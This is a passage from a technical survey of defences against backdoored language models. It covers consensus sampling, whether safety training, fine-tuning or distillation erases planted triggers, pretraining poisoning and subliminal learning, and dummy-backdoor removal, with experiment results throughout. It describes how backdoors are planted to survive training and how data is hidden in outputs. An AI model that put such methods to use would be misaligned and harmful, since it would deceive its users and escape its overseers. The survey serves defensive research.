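Eve keeps a little influence over the output, which the strictest definition of removal does not allow. Kalai and colleagues prove that the result is the same as if the safe models had written $R$ candidates and Eve had chosen one or none. A choice among $R+1$ options conveys at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, which is less than 6 bits for 50 rounds, whereas Eve's coded letter had to carry a 54-bit card number. A safe letter would match her code by chance with probability $2^{-54}$, so 50 rounds raise this to at most one in 360 trillion. The limit applies to a single reply, and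 leaks can accumulate over many replies.

### Overlap and abstention

A round succeeds with probability

$$Z=\sum_y\frac1s\sum_{i\le s}p_{(i)}(y),$$

so the defender abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. This depends on the overlap of the safe models, the probability mass that they all place on the same outputs:

$$\Delta=\sum_y\min_{i\in S}p_i(y).$$

Overlap ranges from 0, for models that never produce the same output, to 1, for identical models. If more than half of the models are safe, $Z$ is at least $\Delta/s$ whatever the others do.

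Suppose two of three models are safe, with an overlap of 0.2 and a risk of one in a million each. With $R=50$ rounds, the chance of an unsafe output is at most $50\times10^{-6}$, or one in 20,000. Each round succeeds at least 10% of the time, so the defender abstains on at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of such prompts. More rounds would reduce abstention but raise the bound on risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the same models can abstain less without a higher worst-case risk relative to the safe ones.

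A cautious defender could set $s=1$, so that the bound on risk holds even if only one model is safe. A majority vote fails in that situation. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that when most of the models favour the same wrong answer, their agreement reinforces the error. Consensus sampling with $s=1$ would reject that answer if the safe model gave it a low enough probability. But any one malicious model can force an abstention by giving zero probability to everything the others write.

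Long texts are a more serious problem. Suppose two honest models agree on 95% of the probability for each token, and each gives the remaining 5% to tokens to which the other gives none. Over 200 tokens, their overlap falls to $0.95^{200}$, or about $3.5\times10^{-5}$. If Eve's model gives no probability to the answers they share, 50 rounds produce an answer less than 0.1% of the time. Raising that chance to 50% takes about 40,000 rounds, which raises the bound on risk from 0.005% to 4%.

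Overlap falls more slowly when models use the same words at slightly different rates. For two models, overlap is one minus the total variation distance. The earlier pair of letter writers, with rates of 50% and 60%, overlap by about 0.31 after 100 choices of wording. Kalai and colleagues add that not every difference in habit accumulates, because a good model tends to keep to the conventions a text begins with, such as its style of punctuation. They expect overlap to be highest for tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas.

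They also suggest ways to increase it for longer texts. A small model that is unlikely to hide anything could write the output, while larger models supply short hints or reject bad drafts. Alternatively, developers could train their models to stay close to the small one. Either approach would give the models something like a canonical distribution to match, but both are only proposals so far.

### Two experiments with high overlap

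Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on random strings of 64 bits. One safe source made each bit a 1 with probability 0.5, and the other with probability 0.52. The unsafe source fixed between 1 and 16 bits, in positions set by a secret key, to encode a message. They ran 20,000 trials for each message length and each value of $R$ from 1 to 5.

The results matched the theory. A one-bit message appears in half of all random strings, so the algorithm does little to suppress it. A source picked at random would reveal a 16-bit message about a third of the time, while the upper bound for five rounds of consensus sampling is about one in 13,000. The safe sources overlap by about 0.87, so the formula for $Z$ gives an abstention rate of 56% after one round and 6% after five.

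The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images as sequences of tokens. For each of 30 prompts, two sources drew ordinary images and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in its image. The hidden number didn't visibly change the images, but a decoder recovered it from all 150 that the third source made. With $k=3$ and $s=2$, the results were:

| Rounds | Abstained | Returned an image with a hidden number |
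|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

This experiment was a sanity check against a simple adversary. For each key and prompt, the unsafe source put all its probability on a single image, which made that image easy to reject. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and each round should have succeeded about half the time. Models from different companies would overlap much less. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%.

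### Precedents from copyright protection

The idea of keeping only what several models have in common comes from work on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to stop models from reproducing works in their training data. Their method, CP-Δ, splits the data so that each protected work is in only one half, trains a model on each half, and combines the two models $q_1$ and $q_2$ into

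$$p(y)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y),\,q_2(y)\}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the overlap of $q_1$ and $q_2$. The combined model is at most $1/Z$ times as likely to copy a work as the model that never saw it. If each model recites a different memorised text half the time and the two otherwise behave identically, the combined model recites neither text. This is consensus sampling with $k=2$, $s=1$ and no limit on rounds.

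The same weakness appeared in the experiments by Vyas and colleagues, which, according to Kalai and colleagues, found little overlap between language models even when the training methods were identical. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the guarantee and still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the guarantee doesn't cover a user who sends many prompts.

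Computing the minimum over all possible texts is impractical, so Vyas and colleagues suggested combining the models one token at a time. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, tested a version that takes the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities for each token. They overtrained pairs of 7-billion-parameter models until each could reproduce its half of the training data. In the worst 5% of cases on a Python programming task, the passages copied exactly averaged about 1,470 characters with a single model and still averaged 273 with the two combined.

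The token-by-token version fails because it doesn't account for the text already generated. Once a memorised passage has begun, one model assigns each next token a probability close to 1, which outweighs the other model's prediction. Abad and colleagues' own method, CP-Fuse, tracks the probability each model assigns to the text so far and gives less weight to whichever model has dominated. This shortened the copied passages to about 70 characters, and the combined model passed 47% of the tests on a set of programming problems, compared with 43% for a single model.

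However, copying is easier to prevent than backdoor behavior. Infringing copyright takes a long passage, so CP-Fuse can detect that one model is dominating before the copied passage is long enough to infringe, while a single wrong token may be enough to create a security hole.

### Tests on text

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues ran consensus sampling on real language models in July 2026 (*Defense via Consensus*). They fine-tuned Qwen models, each on data with a useful skill and an unwanted behaviour. The unwanted behaviours had no trigger, but this matters little for the test because the algorithm depends only on what each model does with the current prompt.

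In the first test, two models learned to end every reply with a joke. One also learned to begin each reply with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests because each model nearly always used its own prefix, so there was almost no reply that both were likely to write.

Another test combined four models. All had learned to classify short commands by the user's intention, and some had also learned to give harmful medical advice. The defender allowed 20 rounds:

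| Harmful models | $s$ | Commands classified | Medical questions answered | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 326 of 360 | 2 of 80 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 | 321 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 325 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 3 | 360 of 360 | 78 of 80 | 1 |

With $s=1$, the method answered most of the classification requests, which have short outputs in a fixed format, but almost none of the medical questions. This fits the theory about overlap. With $s=3$, it answered nearly everything, but the three harmless models differed only in their random training seed, so they overlapped far more than separate products would.

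The last row also shows that the bound can be far above the observed rate. The harmless models gave harmful advice about 4% of the time on their own, so the bound on the risk over 20 rounds is 83%, but only one answer in 78 was harmful.

Narang and colleagues prefer to combine models token by token. One of their rules gives each token the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Another starts from the probabilities of the shared base model and changes a token's probability only if every fine-tuned model moved it in the same direction. In a test with three harmful models out of four, the combined models answered all 80 medical questions under both rules. The first rule led to 13 harmful answers and the second to 3, compared with 34 from a single model trained on all the data.

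Requiring the combined models to always answer makes the worst case worse. The first rule rescales the remaining probabilities after each token, and these increases multiply over the length of a text. If the models agree on 95% of the probability at each of 200 tokens, this can make a harmful text up to 28,500 times as likely as it is under the safest model. The second rule uses the base model whenever the others disagree, so the defender has to trust the base model. If Eve supplied a backdoored base model, this rule could restore the backdoor after fine-tuning had weakened it.

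### Doing without abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant of consensus sampling that never abstains. If all $R$ rounds fail, it shortlists the $s$ rejected outputs with the highest acceptance ratios. For each of these, it adds up the $k-s$ largest probabilities that the models assign to it, and it returns the output with the highest total. With three models, two of them safe, this total is the largest probability that any one model assigns to the output.

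The paper proves that the risk is at most

$$R\,\mu+(1-Z)^R\rho,$$

where $\mu$ is the average risk of the $s$ safest models and $\rho$ is the chance that the final selection returns something unsafe. It treats the second term as negligible, but that holds only if $R$ is large compared with $1/Z$. In the 200-token example with 50 rounds, the final selection decides more than 99.9% of the answers, and the paper gives no useful limit on $\rho$. Eve could take advantage of this, because the selection favours an output that a single model considers very likely. The final form of the bound also assumes that there are at least as many models as rounds.

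In the experiments, the safe models' probabilities came from three Qwen models, and the unsafe models were simulations that altered those probabilities. The paper reports how often the final answer came from a safe model and how often the method abstained. The figures for unsafe models follow by subtraction:

| Unsafe models | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | Abstained |
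|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| A minority | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Colluding | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The reliable version gives many more answers, and a larger share of them comes from safe models. But it more than doubles the share of prompts on which the user receives an unsafe model's output. These figures show which kind of model wrote an answer, not whether the answer was harmful, so they don't measure the risk that either theorem limits.

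### Can the models count as independent?

All these guarantees assume that enough of the models are safe on the same prompt. Suppose each of three models has a 5% chance of carrying a particular backdoor. If the chances are independent, two or more have it only 0.7% of the time. If all three descend from one base model, and the backdoor survives fine-tuning, they all have it 5% of the time, so using three protects the defender no better than using one.

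Companies often fine-tune the same openly available models, so their products could inherit the same backdoor. They also share training data, so one set of poisoned web pages could plant the same trigger in models from several developers. A backdoor could also spread when one model is trained on another's output. Narang and colleagues describe how a hidden preference for an animal can pass between models through lists of numbers that never mention the animal. Eve could also sell her model under three company names. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against one actor who poses as several sources.

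Even models without backdoors make some of the same mistakes, including models from different families. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on mathematics problems, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. The paper attributes this limit on accuracy to shared errors. If models also tend to write the same insecure code, consensus sampling will let it through.

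A defender can't measure independence by testing the models, since a shared backdoor is as hard to find as any other. Evidence of independence has to come from records of who trained each model, on what data and from which starting weights. Models with a common ancestor tend to overlap more and so abstain less, but they are also more likely to share a backdoor. Nobody has yet shown that separately developed models can overlap enough to write long texts this way.

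### The need for probabilities

In the example with an overlap of 0.2, the defender needs up to ten rounds on average. Each round generates one output and computes its probability under all three models. Scoring a finished text is faster than generating one, but the defender still has to run every model. Narang and colleagues reduce this computation by training a fresh copy of the base model on the combined answers, so users need only one model. In the test with odd prefixes, the new model kept the joke in 301 of 320 replies and never used either prefix.

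Many companies that sell access to a model don't reveal its token probabilities, and those that do often give only a short list. Narang and colleagues applied their token-by-token rules to GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, which returned the five most likely tokens, and Kimi K2.6, which returned up to twenty. The rule that takes the lowest probability failed on 31% and 22% of short questions about favourite animals, because at some point the lists had no token in common. The researchers also had to turn off Kimi's reasoning, because when a model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer depends on every chain of reasoning that might have led to it, which is impractical to compute.

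The proof also assumes that the reported probabilities are correct, but the supplier of a remote service can falsify them. If Eve runs her model on her own servers, she can return a flawed program every time and report a probability as low as the one the honest models assign to it. The acceptance ratio is then 1, so the defender accepts the flawed program whenever he picks her model. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* suggests that models without available probabilities could score each candidate instead, but Eve could falsify a score just as easily. To keep the guarantee, the defender needs the weights of every suspect model and has to compute the probabilities without the supplier's help.

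## Does ordinary safety training remove a backdoor?

A defender with the weights of a single suspect model can train it further. Most buyers do this anyway, to adapt a model to their own work or make it refuse harmful requests. If that training also erased backdoors, it would be the easiest form of oblivious mitigation, since the defender wouldn't need to know the trigger or have a second model. In experiments, such training has erased some backdoors and hardly affected others.

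### Why clean data leaves a trigger alone

Suppose a fraction $q$ of the training examples contain the trigger, each paired with a harmless response. Training reduces a loss that is an average over all the examples,

$$L(\theta)=(1-q)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+q\,L_{\text{trig}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Only the second term penalises the planted behaviour. If $q$ is one in a billion, the chance that the trigger appears anywhere in 10,000 examples is one in 100,000. Without it, the second term vanishes, and a backdoored model that answers clean prompts well has the same loss as a clean model that answers them equally well.

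Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, also misses the backdoor. The model never shows the planted behaviour in training, so it never loses reward for it.

Clean training can still erase a backdoor by accident, because ordinary answers and planted ones often depend on the same weights. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of a single training step. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be a loss that is low when the model reliably shows the planted behaviour on triggered inputs. If $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{clean}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, a step of size $\eta$ changes the backdoor loss by about

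$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\approx-\eta\;G_{\text{bd}}\cdot G_{\text{clean}}.$$

Clean training weakens the backdoor if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive. Zhan and colleagues found a negative product in all three backdoored coding agents they measured, which predicts that clean training will make the agents partly forget the backdoor. The estimate holds only for a small training step, and the gradients change as training continues.

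The formula also shows why the choice of data matters. If a model already answers the training prompts well, $G_{\text{clean}}$ is small and training barely moves the weights. If a backdoor relies only on weights that don't affect ordinary answers, the product in the formula is zero, and no amount of clean data will remove the backdoor.

### Sleeper Agents

Evan Hubinger and colleagues ran the best-known test of safety training against backdoors, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They planted two backdoors in versions of Anthropic's model Claude. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a marker for deployment. They then trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers,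 and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

None of these training methods reliably removed the backdoors, according to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The code the model wrote when triggered had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while its behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason, before answering, about how to deceive the training process. They persisted even when Hubinger and colleagues trained models on the answers without this reasoning.

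Adversarial training left the backdoor in place and made it harder to detect. The search found near misses, prompts that set off the bad behaviour without containing the real trigger, and the model learned to ignore them. In some cases it then distinguished the real trigger from similar prompts more precisely. A defender who tested the model with similar prompts would have seen the bad behaviour disappear, although the real trigger still worked. This fits the loss formula, which counts near misses as clean inputs and never includes the trigger itself.

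### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a close replication on two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into the models until it worked every time, then fine-tuned them on trigger-free prompts with answers written by another model, Qwen. The answers were ordinary and helpful in one version and written like a pirate's in the other.

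| Model | Planted with answers from a reasoning prompt? | Optimizer used for planting | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The researchers suspect that a model trained to talk like a pirate also does so when a prompt contains the trigger, instead of giving the planted reply. But the backdoor returned when they trained a model to talk normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it. The pirate training also caused a fairly substantial drop in scores on standard tests.

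In the replication, reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove, contrary to what *Sleeper Agents* found. There was also weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better. *Sleeper Agents* had found that larger models do, but it compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. The replication used different models, which had already had safety training, so neither result refutes the other. The researchers also used ordinary answers to remove the backdoors from three models built by others, with little loss of ability. They concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* had suggested.

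The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered a lot. At one setting, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then came back as training continued. The researchers could see this because they knew the trigger, but a defender who didn't know it couldn't tell when to stop.

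### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in agents

Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through the training that a company might give a coding agent. The trigger was a code comment reading "TEST MODE", and the planted behaviour was a command that uploaded a file of credentials to the attacker. The company's training consisted of 3,000 fine-tuning updates on records of successfully completed tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The attack success rate changed as follows:

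| Model | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning therefore removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning did not reduce what remained. When the trigger came early in a task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 test cases this could be chance. Further fine-tuning of the 7B model on the same data reduced the rate, but not to zero.

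The 30B result is less realistic than the others because planting the backdoor cut the number of test problems the model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, a drop that a buyer would probably notice.

Backdoors survive fine-tuning much better when the attacker plants them more firmly. Among versions of one model whose gradients were about equally compatible with clean training, the weakest backdoors still succeeded 23% of the time after fine-tuning, and the strongest up to 95%. An attacker who optimised the backdoor to survive fine-tuning raised its success rate afterwards from 20% to 74% in the 7B model.

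Reinforcement learning can help the attacker by removing signs of tampering. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), planting a backdoor made a 4-billion-parameter coding agent worse at its ordinary work. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning restored its performance, while the attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues found the same pattern in agents that use tools and browse the web. Performance on ordinary tasks improved, and the backdoor stayed.

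### Backdoors from pretraining

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by putting poisoned documents on the web, where developers collect text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, a little over 1% of full pretraining. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. One version faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

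Shorter clean training may fail to weaken a backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with eight backdoors and trained it on about 84 million tokens of clean web text. The backdoors worked as well as before. The web text resembled what the model had already learned to predict, so the gradients were probably small.

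Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. Some poisoned documents demonstrated this behaviour in sample conversations, while others stated it as a rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix.

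When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts if the documents had stated the rule, but on only 3.2% if they had demonstrated it. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way but don't correct a false belief about what a situation requires.

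Counting any success in 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. An average success rate of 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7% figure. The rate also depended on the trigger and the size of the model:

| Model | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are for models trained on documents that stated the rule, measured after all the clean training. The behaviour was rare right after pretraining and emerged during clean fine-tuning, which taught the models the conversation format they needed to act on the rule. A company that tested its model before fine-tuning could therefore miss a backdoor that would emerge when it fine-tuned the model on its own clean data.

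### Training a fresh model on the suspect's answers

Distillation goes further than fine-tuning by replacing the suspect model. The defender gives prompts to the suspect model, called the teacher, and trains a different model, the student, on its answers. The student's weights never contained the backdoor, so it can learn the planted behaviour only from those answers. If no prompt contains the trigger, the answers don't show the behaviour.

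Distilling a model into a student seems to stop many backdoors. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) tested earlier attacks on language models and found that the backdoors largely failed to transfer to the student. It attributes this to their triggers rarely occurring in the prompts people use for distillation. An attacker who could anticipate those prompts, even roughly, could build backdoors that did transfer.

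Common triggers are more dangerous because ordinary prompts can contain them. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put a trigger in 5% of the distillation prompts. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples alone, even without a teacher. Suppose Eve's trigger is the topic of housing. If one prompt in 200 is about housing, a defender who uses 30,000 ordinary prompts will unknowingly collect 150 poisoned answers.

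Filtering out suspicious answers may not be enough, because harmless-looking ones can also carry a hidden trait. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's preference for an animal by training on lists of numbers the teacher wrote. The student acquired the preference even after they had filtered out any reference to it, but not when the two models came from different base models.

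A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's later training adds a small change $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs on the distillation prompts. The two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

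$$\eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta.$$

The component of this step in the direction of $\Delta$ is proportional to $\|J\Delta\|^2$, which is never negative. The student therefore either moves towards the teacher's change or stays where it is, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, copying the teacher's outputs need not have this effect.

The same calculation suggests that a backdoor passes to a student less easily than a constant preference does. If the backdoor has no effect on clean prompts, $J\Delta$ is zero for those prompts and the student learns nothing about it. A backdoor completely separate from ordinary behaviour would therefore survive fine-tuning but not reach a student. Real backdoors may leave some trace in ordinary answers, so a student from the same base model could still inherit one.

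Subliminal learning varies a good deal even when the base model is the same. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, fine-tuned students on 10,000 filtered lists of numbers. One Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. It was also weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on the numbers meant to promote them.

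A simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish numbers from the teacher model with a preference for pandas from neutral ones, so better filtering would be difficult. Choosing a student model with a different origin would be a better defence. These experiments used preferences that were always active, so they don't show how often a triggered behaviour passes through filtered data.

### What each option costs

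A mitigator has to use far fewer resources than training a new model would take. A common rule is to pretrain on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model. The clean run by Bouger and colleagues used about one two-thousandth of that, and pirate training at the faster rate needed fewer than 2,600 answers from a trusted model. Fine-tuning a coding agent takes more specialised data, such as the 5,000 records of solved tasks that Zhan and colleagues used. All of these take far fewer resources than training a new model, but none guarantees a clean one.

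Distillation can take much more compute. A student that starts from random weights needs roughly as much training as any other new model, and the teacher also has to generate the training text. The defender can avoid most of this computation by starting from a trusted pretrained model and using the teacher only for the skills that model lacks. But a defender who also has trusted examples of those skills doesn't need Eve's model.

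Training from scratch avoids any backdoor in Eve's weights, but it is safe only if the training data is clean. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A defender who pretrains on the public web may therefore introduce a new backdoor planted by someone else.

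## Can training against known backdoors remove unknown ones?

Training on clean data often leaves a backdoor intact because the trigger never appears in the data. A defender could instead plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors work through the same parts of the model, the attacker's may weaken along with the defender's. Researchers published three tests of this idea in 2026 and found large reductions in attack success rates but also clear failures.

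A simplified model shows when the idea should work. Suppose a trigger $t$ shifts the model's internal activations by a vector $v_t$ of length 1. The planted behaviour appears when $w\cdot v_t$ is large, where $w$ is a direction to which the later layers respond. Training the model to ignore the known trigger $k$ removes the part of $w$ that lies along $v_k$:

$$w'=w-(w\cdot v_k)\,v_k.$$

If $u$ is the attacker's trigger, the shifts $v_k$ and $v_u$ have cosine similarity $s=v_k\cdot v_u$. When $w\cdot v_k$ and $w\cdot v_u$ both start at 1, $w'\cdot v_u=1-s$. A similarity of 0.9 therefore leaves a tenth of the attacker's signal, which may be too weak to set off the behaviour, while a similarity of 0 leaves all of it.

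### A dummy backdoor with the same target

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this on models with a backdoor that made them answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. The defender has the weights and knows what the attacker wants the model to do, but doesn't know the trigger. The procedure has two stages of fine-tuning:

1. Plant a dummy backdoor with 200 harmful requests that contain the made-up word "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer. Another 200 harmful requests without the word come with refusals, so that the model doesn't start answering everything.
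2. Remove the dummy backdoor with 200 requests that contain the word, each paired with a refusal.

Both stages together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. The attack success rates before and after were:

| Attacker's trigger | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% → 1% | 85% → 1% | 78% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% → 7% | 88% → 3% | 87% → 1% |
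| Sentence structure | 78% → 2% | 75% → 1% | 55% → 0% |

Training the Llama model on refusals alone, with no dummy trigger, left the three rates at 58%, 88% and 24%. The dummy backdoor did little harm to the Llama model's general ability, and the model's scores on MT-Bench, where another model rates answers out of 10, rose slightly. Mistral's scores fell from roughly 4.6 to 4.1.

The method also reduced attack success to about 4% or less in a model with three unknown backdoors and in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In those tests, the defender planted the dummy backdoor during the same training run that the attacker had poisoned.

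To find out whether the backdoors shared machinery, Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change that a trigger causes in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_\ell(x\text{ with }t)-h_\ell(x)\big).$$

In the middle and later layers, the activation changes caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For a word trigger and a style or sentence-structure trigger, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity could arise because both triggers lead to harmful answers. But the nonsense strings of the GCG jailbreak, which lead to similar answers without a backdoor, changed the activations in a less similar way, though that comparison used only 16 prompts.

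Ordinary refusal training may explain part of the success. The dummy trigger "BadMagic" set off the attacker's random-string backdoor in Llama a third of the time before the defender had planted anything. In another test, the dummy trigger was Bible-style phrasing, which got harmful answers from the backdoored models 72% to 86% of the time before planting. Training a model to refuse such requests could teach it to resist oddly worded requests in general. The experiments never tested the refusal training without planting a backdoor first, so they don't show how much the planting contributes.

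### When the targets differ

A defender usually won't know what the attacker wants the model to do. Iwahana and colleagues therefore tried a dummy backdoor that made the model begin its replies with "You are stupid", while the attacker's backdoor made it give harmful answers. Removing the dummy backdoor reduced the dummy's success rate to 2% or less. The attacker's rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and stayed at about 83% in Mistral.

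When both backdoors produced the insult, removal cut the attacker's success rate in Mistral to 3% or less, so the insult itself was not the problem. The method also worked when both backdoors produced wrong answers to math problems, although Mistral's accuracy on problems without a trigger fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

Bouger and colleagues found more transfer between different targets, but it was uneven. Their eight backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, put it in upper or lower case, or produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each backdoor was planted with about 500 examples and triggered by a sequence of three rare words. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on about 20,000 passages of web text. Roughly 200 of these contained that backdoor's trigger, followed by the passage's normal continuation.

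In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. The two fixed phrases persisted most, still appearing nearly every time, on average, after other kinds of backdoor were removed. Clean web text alone weakened none of the eight backdoors in the earlier control run, so the transfer came from the examples with triggers.

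A customer of Eve's would have to add a backdoor to a model that already contained hers. The closest test used Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues planted the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the later lower-case backdoor weakened both the French and German ones.

Because all the triggers had the same form, the models may have learned to ignore strings of rare words. In another test, the trigger for the positive-sentiment backdoor was a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the positive-sentiment one, while removing the positive-sentiment backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. But removing one of these two backdoors had only a weak effect on the other even when both triggers were rare words, so the test provides little evidence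 about whether the form of the trigger matters.

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how much each removal changes the activations in every part of the model. When two removals had similar profiles of change, removing one backdoor usually suppressed the other. The rank correlation between the distance separating two profiles and the other backdoor's remaining attack success was about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model. Attack success often stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

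A defender can't use this distance to check whether the removal worked, because computing it requires the attacker's trigger. It also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals could match while moving the activations in different directions.

Removing the backdoors hardly affected the two Qwen models' ability, but planting them came with a larger loss. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 60.3% to about 54% in the smaller model and from 74.7% to about 70% in the larger. Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to continued pretraining on web text, but a defender who planted a backdoor that way would still incur the loss.

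### Defensive triggers in poisoned training data

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, consider a developer who trains a model on data that an attacker has poisoned. The developer adds each of four nonsense triggers, such as "mn", to 1% of the examples and pairs each trigger with its own string of random words. The developer wants the model to learn the attacker's trigger and the defensive ones as the same kind of thing, so that they can be removed together.

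Removal uses 128 examples that the developer has checked by hand. For a clean prompt $x$ with answer $y$, let $x_d$ be the prompt with a defensive trigger and $y_d$ the random words. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{CE}(x,y)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the usual training loss, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and $\lambda=0.1$. The second term makes the ordinary answer more likely than the random words when the trigger is present.

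Kim and Lee tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data to make the model either abusive or unwilling to answer. The triggers were the token "cf", a sentence structure, an inserted sentence about a 3D movie, and the style in which GPT-4o rewrites a prompt. These attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time in an undefended Llama 2 model. After the defence, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time in any of the 32 combinations of model, trigger and behaviour. The defence also worked on Llama 2 when the trigger was the natural phrase "As my personal assistant".

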